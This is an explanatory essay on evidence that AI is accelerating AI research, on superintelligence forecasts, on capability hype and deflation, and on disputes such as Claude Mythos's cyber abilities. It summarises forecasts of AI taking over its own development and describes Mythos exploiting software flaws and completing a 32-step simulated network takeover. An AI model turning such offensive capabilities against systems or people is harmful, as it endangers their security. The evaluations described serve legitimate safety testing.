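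The estimate is less firm than "twice as fast" suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR says this drop may have occurred because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals', or because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case some of the acceleration is an illusion. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the public models alone could show a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived and otherwise no change of pace. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make that reading hard to defend.

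The public has reasonable evidence that Anthropic's scores rose faster, but has to trust METR's judgement about why. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers. METR was free to disclose the removals and say which conclusions depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

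METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), says that Anthropic's models of mid-July may already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. It agrees with Anthropic that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe. In early November Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it might soon meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration. An amended filing on 10 November said that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

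### From faster research to superintelligence

AI that speeds up AI research produces runaway progress only if its ability to find improvements grows faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes 12 months to build and each later one takes two-thirds as long as the one before. The generations then take 12 months, eight, and a little over five, and any number of them would fit within three years. If each generation instead takes a quarter longer than the last, they take 12, 15 and about 19 months, and progress slows down even if AI does all the work.

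Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the METR result points towards the first case. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She notes that models improve both because researchers find better methods and because companies use more computing power. Growth in computing power has not sped up enough to explain the change, so a doubling of overall progress means that methods must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times (3 if methods used to supply half of all progress, 2.5 if they supplied two-thirds). Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, finding methods three times as fast with the same computers takes nine times the labour. Since researchers find the easy ideas first, Cotra estimates roughly ten times the labour.

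AI would be helping each researcher at Anthropic as much as having ten days for every calendar day. Better models should then raise the figure further. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

The same arithmetic can support a more cautious view. If ten times the labour only doubles the pace, something other than labour is holding research back. If methods and computing power each supply half of progress, going from twice to four times the old pace would require methods to improve seven times as fast as they originally did. That would take 49 times the original labour, and more once the easy ideas were gone. AI labour might grow that quickly, because companies can run more copies of better models, but METR's result doesn't establish that it will. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further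 acceleration over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Cotra finds some support in Anthropic employees' informal reports of a roughly 12-fold speed-up. METR itself had warned about this kind of evidence in May, in its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report (METR, 2026). It objected to the small sample and framing of a staff survey, and said its own research showed how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

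The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within a week of the assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance that the AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

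They reached this forecast by several routes. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gives the second half of 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI already does gives late 2027, while extending reports of how much AI speeds up employees gives mid-2028. A fuller simulation, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. The agreement between these routes counts for less because several depend on data from one company and some depend on the same METR estimate. The forecasters acknowledge that their model had missed badly, and they could not say with confidence what had gone wrong. They think METR's estimate implies that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026, and even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration.

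### Work that nobody can mark automatically

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport thinks all such extrapolation is misguided. He writes that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, that scaling up language models won't be "nearly enough", and that many key technical innovations are still missing. He dismisses recursive self-improvement as a "rhetorical crutch" that lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with the technical details.

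But companies have not relied on scale alone. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, identifies four sources of progress: training on more data with more computing power, reinforcement learning (in which a model practises and gets rewards for success), more computation while the model answers, and better software for running agents. All four have kept working. Newport's remark about self-improvement has also become harder to defend since METR looked for the effect inside a laboratory and found some of it. But AI is noticeably better at helping researchers work faster than at having the ideas that Newport considers missing.

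METR's November update tested this directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of the new tests. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning is most effective when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

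There is a similar gap in ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's capability index, but none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the most detailed statistical case against the short timelines. It compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. For the best models of September 2026, the extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its real research tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes).

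METR would not be very surprised by a gap. In its explanation of time horizons, it warns that real work is messier than its tasks, and that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. The 26.7-hour figure is also an extrapolation, not a METR measurement. Naam's critics have suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. Naam replies that Anthropic could settle whether it is far ahead by publishing data as detailed as OpenAI's, and calls its secrecy irresponsible.

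Even a gap of 133 times would take only about seven doublings to close. If horizons on real work doubled every four months, they would reach today's extrapolated figure in a little over two years. At seven months per doubling, it would take about four years. A low level today is therefore weaker evidence against short timelines than slow growth would be. Naam reports that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than either the extrapolation or the AI Futures Project's original scenario implied. Four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, but if the next year looks the same, the case for superintelligence by 2028 will be much weaker.

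### "AI as normal technology"

The best-developed alternative to the superintelligence view is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to unfold over decades. They distinguish between developing AI methods, building products that use them, and the adoption of those products by people and institutions. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt factories around electric power and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, banks and governments to be at least as slow, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. Responding to METR's November tests, Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and, in keeping with this view, told *MIT Technology Review* that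 he was not surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks.

Physical delays like the ones Kevin Kelly described for research on ageing cells would also slow transformation. A new power line needs permits, steel and workers however good its design. Even a very capable AI would have to wait for these, or persuade people to change the rules.

So far the economy looks roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. Todd, who expects AGI soon, agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on total output or employment. At the end of 2025 people were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks, more than the 4% most forecasters had expected but still a small share.

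AI companies' revenue has been growing much faster than one would expect of a slow technology. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the combined revenue of leading companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of eight times in early 2026. Part of this apparent acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total, because its revenue was growing about ten times a year while OpenAI's was growing three to four times. $100 billion is still only about a thousandth of the world economy.

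Slow adoption is a good argument against imminent transformation but a much weaker one against imminent self-improvement. AI companies can use AI in their own research without waiting for hospitals or banks to change. They write the software, own or rent the computers and can adopt a new model on the day they finish it. If AI improved mainly inside those companies, the economy could look normal until quite late. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that AI needs experience of the wider world to work well there, and that a laboratory can't get this experience from benchmarks. The gap between METR's tasks and real work supports that answer somewhat.

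Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics and thinks it reasonable to start with strong doubts about any prediction of the fastest change in human history. But he knows of no decisive sceptical argument. He thinks the good ones show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and transformation more gradual than believers expect. People who expect superintelligence in 2028 and people who expect it in 2045 both take the prospect seriously, though the difference matters a great deal to someone writing a law or choosing a career.

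### Whose forecasts have held up

Both sides have made predictions that can now be checked. Williams recounts that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with a proven record of predicting events) gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025. One surprise doesn't discredit a forecaster, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. But when Todd scored forecasts against 18 months of progress, he found that other forecasts had also underestimated AI. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, while AI researchers had done better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. For example, most forecasters had expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers,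 the median guess for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but AI solved one in less than two years.

Todd's own forecasts, though higher than most, were also too low. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

Kokotajlo has one of the better forecasting records among believers. In 2021 he wrote a scenario of how AI would develop up to 2026, and Williams judges that it has held up surprisingly well. His next scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), described AI taking over its own development during 2027. The forecasters considered that the most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted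 speed, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The forecasters had expected a score of 85% on a well-known coding benchmark by mid-2025, but the best model at that time scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than they predicted. The forecasters graded themselves, but they published the individual predictions so that others could check them.

The same authors have moved their expected dates back and forth. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate for fully automated programming was 2029. By April it was mid-2028, and in November the group chose 2027 for the harder goal of replacing researchers. Forecasters should revise their forecasts when the evidence changes, but a date that moves by a year or more within ten months should not be treated as precise.

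Company leaders have been the main group to err in the other direction. In April 2025 Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of security, told the news site Axios that AI "virtual employees", with their own roles, memories and company accounts, would begin to appear on corporate networks within a year. That forecast counts as a miss because companies adopted AI agents quickly, but mostly as tools that their human staff start and supervise. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

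The survey that sceptics favour also dates from early 2025, when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, reported the views of 475 AI researchers. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) reports that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question did not cover when AGI would arrive, so a researcher could have agreed with the majority and still expected AGI soon from a new approach. The answers also predate the spread of reasoning models and agents, the mathematical results of 2026 and the acceleration at Anthropic. Whether these developments contradict the 76% depends partly on whether reinforcement learning on top of a language model counts as a "current approach" of early 2025. The technique was already in use then, but companies had only begun to apply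 it on a large scale.

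## What counts as hype about AI capability

Capability hype is a public claim about what AI can do that goes beyond the speaker's evidence in a way that serves the speaker or the field. Whether a claim is hype depends on the evidence the speaker had at the time, not on whether the claim later proved true. Jason Clinton's forecast of AI "virtual employees", for example, was wrong, but that alone doesn't make it hype.

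A hypothetical company has a program that looks for broken bones in X-rays. In a test on 100 fractures from one hospital, the program finds 90 and the hospital's doctors find 88. The head of the company could make any of these statements in public.

| Statement | Circumstances | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| "It found 90 of 100 fractures." | The hospital had mislabelled its images and the true figure was 70, but nobody had reason to suspect this. | Honest error |
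| "It has a 70% chance of passing a national trial by 2028." | The program fails the trial, but 70% was a fair reading of the evidence. | Failed forecast |
| "I have never been so excited about a project." | The head means it. | Enthusiasm |
| "It reads X-rays better than doctors do." | The head has only the one test to go on. | Capability hype |
| "It found 99 of 100 fractures." | The head knows the figure is 90 and is raising money. | Fraud |

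Fraud requires deliberate deception and hype doesn't. Someone who has watched the program succeed all month may sincerely believe that it beats doctors.

### True claims and sincere claims

Even if the national trial shows that the program is better than doctors, the company head's earlier claim was still hype, because it relied on a lead of two fractures at one hospital. The claim would have been right by luck, which gives listeners no reason to trust the company head's next one.

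A false claim made in good faith can be an honest error or hype. The head who reported 90 fractures from mislabelled images made an honest error, because a proper test appeared to support the figure. If the head had sincerely concluded from the same test that the program would work in every hospital, that would have been hype, because a test at one hospital can't show that.

The philosopher Adriana Placani defines hype differently, as "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance". *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) adopts her definition. Under it, whether a claim is hype depends on what the AI can do, so the lucky guess about X-rays would not count. Placani's definition is often easier to apply, since outsiders can test a product but can't easily find out what its seller knew. The evidence-based definition is better for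 judging speakers, and it works for claims about systems that don't exist yet.

It can be hard to apply in practice, though, because AI companies hold evidence they don't publish, such as the material Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. When an executive makes a striking claim about an unreleased model, outsiders may have good reason to withhold belief but be unable to show that the claim is hype.

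### From a modest result to a large claim

A sound result can grow into a large claim through small steps that may each look reasonable to the person taking them. The first step is often to describe the result in words normally used for human minds. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that language models solve more problems when they write out intermediate text first. The researchers called this text a "chain of thought" and left open whether the model was "actually 'reasoning'". But as LaCroix and colleagues point out, the paper's title leaves out this caution and says that the method "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models".

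Later, the technical reports for GPT-4 and for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, presented better scores on standard benchmarks as better "reasoning capabilities". A high score on mathematics and programming problems is good evidence of skill at those problems, but "reasoning capabilities" suggests a general ability, which a reader might expect to work equally well on a family quarrel or a city budget.

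A company also chooses what its audience sees in a demonstration. In December 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to chat in real time with a person drawing a duck. Google had actually given the model still images and written prompts, and had shortened its answers for the video. Gemini did recognise the duck, but the video was not evidence that it could hold such a conversation in real time.

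Companies can also change what a word means. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the work a system can do. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a different threshold, at least $100 billion in profits. A company could reach that figure by selling fairly ordinary AI to many customers, or miss it with brilliant AI if competition kept prices low. If the two companies had announced AGI on that basis, most of the public would have misunderstood them.

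Repetition in the press adds to the hype. In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters an early learning program by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. After about 50 attempts, it could tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a computer able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". LaCroix and colleagues compare this with an article in the same newspaper some 60 years later about the game-playing program AlphaZero, which it said "seemed to express insight". The later article is a much milder case, because AlphaZero really could beat anyone at chess and only the description of how it played was open to dispute.

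Investors back such claims with money. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that venture capitalists, who fund young companies in the hope of very large returns, openly encourage founders to overpromise. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, the largest funding round by a private technology company up to that time. The stated purpose included AGI research, but investors could also see how quickly ChatGPT was gaining users, so we can't tell from the size of the round how much they invested because of talk about AGI.

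### McDermott's test

The classic warning about such language came from an AI researcher. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained that programmers named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce. A researcher would call the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND, then treat the name as a substitute for evidence that it understood anything. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics" and thought they were most likely to mislead the programmers themselves.

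As a remedy, he proposed that the researcher call the loop "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes that G0034 implements some part of understanding. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes this proposal secondhand from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell.

McDermott's test of giving a program a dull name, such as G0034, still works on the AI of 2026, and some claims pass it. If G0034 writes a proof and a separate program checks every line, the achievement is just as impressive as it would be under another name. The claim that "G0034 was frightened of being switched off" is much less convincing than the same claim about an "assistant" with a friendly human name, because it would need evidence other than the name. McDermott objected to names used in place of evidence, so his argument doesn't rule out giving an impressive name to a program that has proved impressive.

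### Words with two meanings

McDermott worried mainly about researchers fooling themselves. LaCroix and colleagues describe how the same habit misleads a wider public. Many words are polysemous, meaning they have several related senses, which is usually harmless. They call polysemy "strategic" when a term has a narrow technical sense for specialists and a richer human one for everyone else, and the speaker benefits from both. An "agent" in everyday speech deliberates, pursues its own goals and may be to blame for what it does, but in AI the word can mean little more than a program that takes inputs and selects actions. A company can advertise agents that "show reasoning, planning, and memory", as Google did, and fall back on the technical sense if anyone objects.

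They call this practice "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight". The speaker doesn't have to intend the misunderstanding, as long as it was foreseeable and someone chose a familiar word when a new one was available. "Hallucination", for example, has had several technical meanings. In 1982, researchers in text processing used it for cases where a system completely misread a text and gave no sign of the error. In image processing, it later became a positive term for useful details that a program invented. Today it mostly means a language model's false statements, and newspaper readers have no way of knowing that it implies nothing about perception.

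The account explains well how a public can come away with a false belief although no single sentence was a lie. It has less to offer on how often this happens, because the paper analyses words and doesn't measure what readers take from them. LaCroix and colleagues also go further than their own argument allows when they write that utopian and catastrophic talk about AI has the same end-goal, hype "for the accumulation of capital". Having argued that glosslighting needs no intention, they can't infer a shared purpose from the words alone. (Whether warnings of catastrophe work as advertising is a separate question, which the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" covers.)

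The double meanings don't always favour the industry. Calling a product an "agent" makes it sound capable, but it also leads people to ask who is responsible when the agent breaks into somebody's computer.

### Claims with no date to check

Most hype is short-lived. A company launches a product, expectations rise, customers try it, and some are disappointed. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI hype is a different kind, which he calls "deep hype". It promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so the promise is nearly impossible to verify now, and a disappointing product launch cannot refute it. Uncertainty helps sustain this hype. Nobody has settled what AGI is, what it would be used for, when it will arrive or how it will make money, so investors and officials can imagine their own answers.

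He illustrates the problem with dates. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. In September 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and a month later Anthropic's Dario Amodei said powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might also take much longer. In June 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind named 2030.

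The examples vary in quality. Different people giving different dates is ordinary disagreement. Legg's forecast has a year and a probability, so people will be able to hold him to it. Altman's is much vaguer. His "few thousand" days could end in March 2030 if he means two thousand, or in June 2038 if he means five thousand. Amodei's range is vaguer still, because "or much later" covers every outcome except never.

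A claim can have evidence behind it even if it can't be verified today. People trust eclipse predictions made centuries ahead because the same methods have worked for every eclipse so far. Forecasters of superintelligence have no method that reliable, but they can commit themselves to intermediate predictions. *AI 2027* did this, and its forecasters later graded their own predictions for 2025. "Deep hype" is a useful name for forecasts that lack such intermediate predictions. The term fits badly when Belsunces Gonçalves applies it to AGI as a whole, because AGI is the subject of careful forecasts as well as sales talk. A confident claim that AGI will never exist can't be verified today either.

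### "Superintelligence" as a brand

Until 2025 "superintelligence" mostly referred to a hypothetical system, but companies then began to qualify the term. In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone, which would help people pursue their goals, make things and be better friends. He wrote that superintelligence was now in sight and that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves. The letter contained no data on this self-improvement and didn't define superintelligence. An assistant could help someone be a better friend without outperforming the best humans at anything.

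In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence". He made clear that he meant very advanced AI that stays within limits and serves people, and that he expected it to lean towards particular fields, with medical diagnosis as a leading example. But a system that surpasses doctors at diagnosis need only be superhuman at that task, so Microsoft could reach its goal without building a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

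The US government has stretched the word "superintelligence" furthest. Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* that President Trump had complained since July 2025 that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and that he tried out "supreme intelligence" in December. On 22 September 2026, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that all US documents would now use the "much more accurate" term "super intelligence". Walker (2026) noted in *Trump orders AI rebrand as "super intelligence"* that the term already had a meaning and that it was unclear whether Trump intended it. In the same speech, Trump rejected international control of AI as a "globalist scheme", according to RTL Today's *'Globalist scheme': Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026).

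The White House followed a week later with a written order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), dated 29 September. It directs the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, and not to acknowledge the old term. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. The order cites only one consultation, a poll on Trump's social network in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, cites a YouGov poll from the same month in which 53% of respondents thought "artificial intelligence" the better term and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

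Trump's order defines Super Intelligence as whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes that definition, which covers any machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" towards goals people set. This includes email spam filters. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a better definition for Congress. That period ended in late November, and Giella was still quoting the original definition on 6 December.

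This is close to a textbook case of strategic polysemy, because the name suggests machines far beyond human ability while the legal text commits the government to nothing new. If the term is read as the order defines it, the order makes no claim about capability and so can't be hype. But Trump said that the new name was more accurate, and the order presents today's advancing systems as the start of "a new era of Super Intelligence". No existing system is superintelligent in the word's established sense, so those statements go beyond the evidence. Lawler describes the name change as part of an effort by politicians and technology executives to escape AI's bad reputation, as protests against data centres were spreading.

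Several executives adopted the term. Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceX's AI unit SpaceXSI, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang began calling data centres "super intelligence factories". Representatives of some AI companies told Lawler that their companies generally supported the change and planned to say "SI" when dealing with the government. Others didn't expect the term to catch on elsewhere. In *SIgh*, Siegler (2026) interprets the word as a loyalty test, since Trump had called people who keep saying "artificial intelligence" the enemy. Siegler thinks large companies have little choice but to use it.

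Other critics object to what the name implies. *A Guide to Which AI CEOs Now Say ‘Super Intelligence’* (Pearl, 2026) argues that superintelligence is a different concept from AI and often has nothing to do with it. According to *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters* (Litt, 2026), public language already stresses the intelligence too much and the artifice too little. *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026) calls on regulators to give up all human metaphors for AI, including the term "artificial intelligence". Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a language model near or past the high bar of real superintelligence.

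Lieu's remark points to a practical difficulty with the word "superintelligence". Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence, by which he means machines that could escape human control. Meanwhile, the White House has launched a competition in which children explore "super intelligence". Someone who hears only the phrase might reasonably think Sanders wants to ban the competition.

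### When exaggeration breaks the law

Hype can become illegal when a seller makes false or misleading statements to customers or investors about a product's use of AI, a practice known as AI washing. In the United States, the main enforcers are the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers.

In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. Saniger had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors alleged that the automation rate was effectively zero and that contract workers in the Philippines filled in the orders by hand. In January 2025 the SEC had settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had said the system removed the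 need for human order-takers, but the vast majority of orders still needed a person's help.

The FTC's case against Workado, also from April 2025, concerned a tool for detecting AI-written text that the company advertised as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the tool was trained mainly on academic writing and was right only 53% of the time on ordinary text, barely better than chance. The FTC doesn't have to prove that a seller meant to deceive, so a company that believes its own claims can still break consumer law.

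All these cases concerned claims about the present, which an investigator could check by counting the orders that people typed or running the detector on a sample of text. There is no comparable test for "Superintelligence is in sight". US courts treat very vague praise as "puffery", which no reasonable buyer or investor would rely on. A 1995 law also protects listed companies from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements if they add meaningful warnings, or if the person suing can't prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. An honestly held opinion is generally lawful too, unless the speaker misleads people about its basis by leaving out facts.

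These protections have limits. The 1995 law doesn't bind the SEC, and it doesn't cover a company's first sale of shares to the public. A chief executive who promised investors superintelligence by 2028 while privately telling colleagues it was impossible could be in serious trouble. So could one who attached a false statement about the present to a vague prediction. An investigator with access could check, for instance, whether a company's systems already improve themselves. But regulators can do little about most talk of future superintelligence, because it is sincere or vague, or appears in essays and interviews that don't directly sell anything.

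### When critics go beyond the evidence

Defenders of AI reply that its critics exaggerate too, by overstating its limits. This deflation can be defined much as hype is. It is a public claim that AI can't do something, or is much less capable than it is, made beyond the speaker's evidence and in the speaker's interest. Critics usually have less money at stake than companies, but deflation can still help them attract readers, win research grants and keep a reputation for not being fooled.

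Somebody might say that the hypothetical X-ray program "only matches patterns of pixels, so it can't detect fractures". The first half may be a fair description of how the program works, but the second half contradicts a test in which it found 90 fractures. Many deflationary claims similarly use a true description of how a system works in place of a test of what it can do.

LaCroix and colleagues write that an "agentic" system is just a loop that generates text, calls other software and repeats, and that its novelty lies mostly in the label. The description is accurate, and their main point is that the loop involves no agency in the human sense. But the description doesn't show how much the loop can get done, and by 2026 such loops were finishing software projects that would take a skilled person more than a day. They also call the benchmark gains of GPT-4 and R1 "alleged", but DeepSeek made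 R1 available to download, so anyone who doubted its results could have repeated the tests.

Sinha states that a language model "has no concept of truth, falsehood, or reality", because it produces true and false sentences by the same process of prediction. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, however, had reported in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that the internal activity of large language models differs consistently between simple true statements and simple false ones. This falls well short of showing that a model understands truth as a person does, but Sinha's unqualified claim still goes beyond the evidence. Because the claim also supports Sinha's case against human metaphors, it counts as mild deflation by the adapted definition.

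Critics can doubt a claim about AI capability without deflating it, as long as the claim is unproven. McDermott held that a researcher who names a loop UNDERSTAND is begging the question "until proven innocent", which puts the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim. In December 2024, a critic who thought AI was decades away from solving a major open problem in mathematics agreed with many AI researchers, and their forecast turned out to be wrong. Someone who makes the same statement at the end of 2026, after the proofs have been published, is deflating.

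## Three disputed capability claims and what later evidence showed

Enough evidence has come out about three AI disputes from 2025 and 2026 to compare what people said at the time with what outsiders later found. The disputes concern a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release, AI's ability to do new mathematics, and whether AI makes programmers faster. For each one, this section covers the claim, the evidence offered for it, what critics said, what independent tests found, and who turned out to be closer to the truth.

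### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave access to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, so that they could repair their own software first. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, by security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie, lists the main evidence. The model had found thousands of flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD. It had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous flagship model had managed two. Security contractors who reviewed 198 of its reports agreed with its severity ratings 89% of the time.

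Anthropic wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". Taken literally, this describes slightly less than superhuman ability, since the best people are still ahead. The *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman went much further, writing that "Superintelligent A.I. is arriving faster than anticipated, at least in this area".

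In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was…*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought that the public had been "played". He said Anthropic had made the test easier by turning off sandboxing, which keeps a compromised program away from the rest of the computer. He also said that models anyone can download could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models.

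Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected mainly that Anthropic had given no comparison with existing security tools and no false-positive rate. Without that rate, nobody could tell how often the model flagged sound code. She added that experts could not validate the claims themselves because Anthropic had withheld the model. Another commentator, Henry Ajder, disagreed that the announcement was "security theatre" and thought the claims looked substantial.

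In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport argued that the ability was not new. In 2024, researchers had reported that GPT-4 could exploit 87% of the known vulnerabilities they gave it, and an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found more than 500 unknown ones. On one security benchmark, Mythos scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, a gain Newport called "solid incremental progress". The gain looks larger when measured by failure rate, which fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%.

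Anthropic's claim of "thousands" of severe flaws relied on 198 manual reviews, which is a decent sample, although Tom's Hardware called the announcement a sales pitch because the number was so small. If Anthropic had picked the reports at random, the margin of error on the 89% agreement about severity would be only about four percentage points. Khlaaf and Schneier raised a more serious problem, which is that agreement about severity doesn't show how many reports were false alarms.

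The other weak objection was that small, cheap models could find the same flaws. It came from an experiment by the security company Aisle, and Newport, Marcus and Schneier all relied on findings of this kind. A reader commenting under Newport's article pointed out that Aisle had shown its models the faulty piece of code directly, often with a hint. Aisle acknowledged this in its report and described the results as an upper bound on what the models would achieve alone. Recognising a flaw in a piece of code that someone has already picked out is much easier than finding that piece in a very large codebase.

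The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, did get access. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level security puzzles that no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Newport had suggested that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a handful of benchmarks, but such tuning would not obviously help on AISI's private network.

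AISI also noted that its simulated network had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system.

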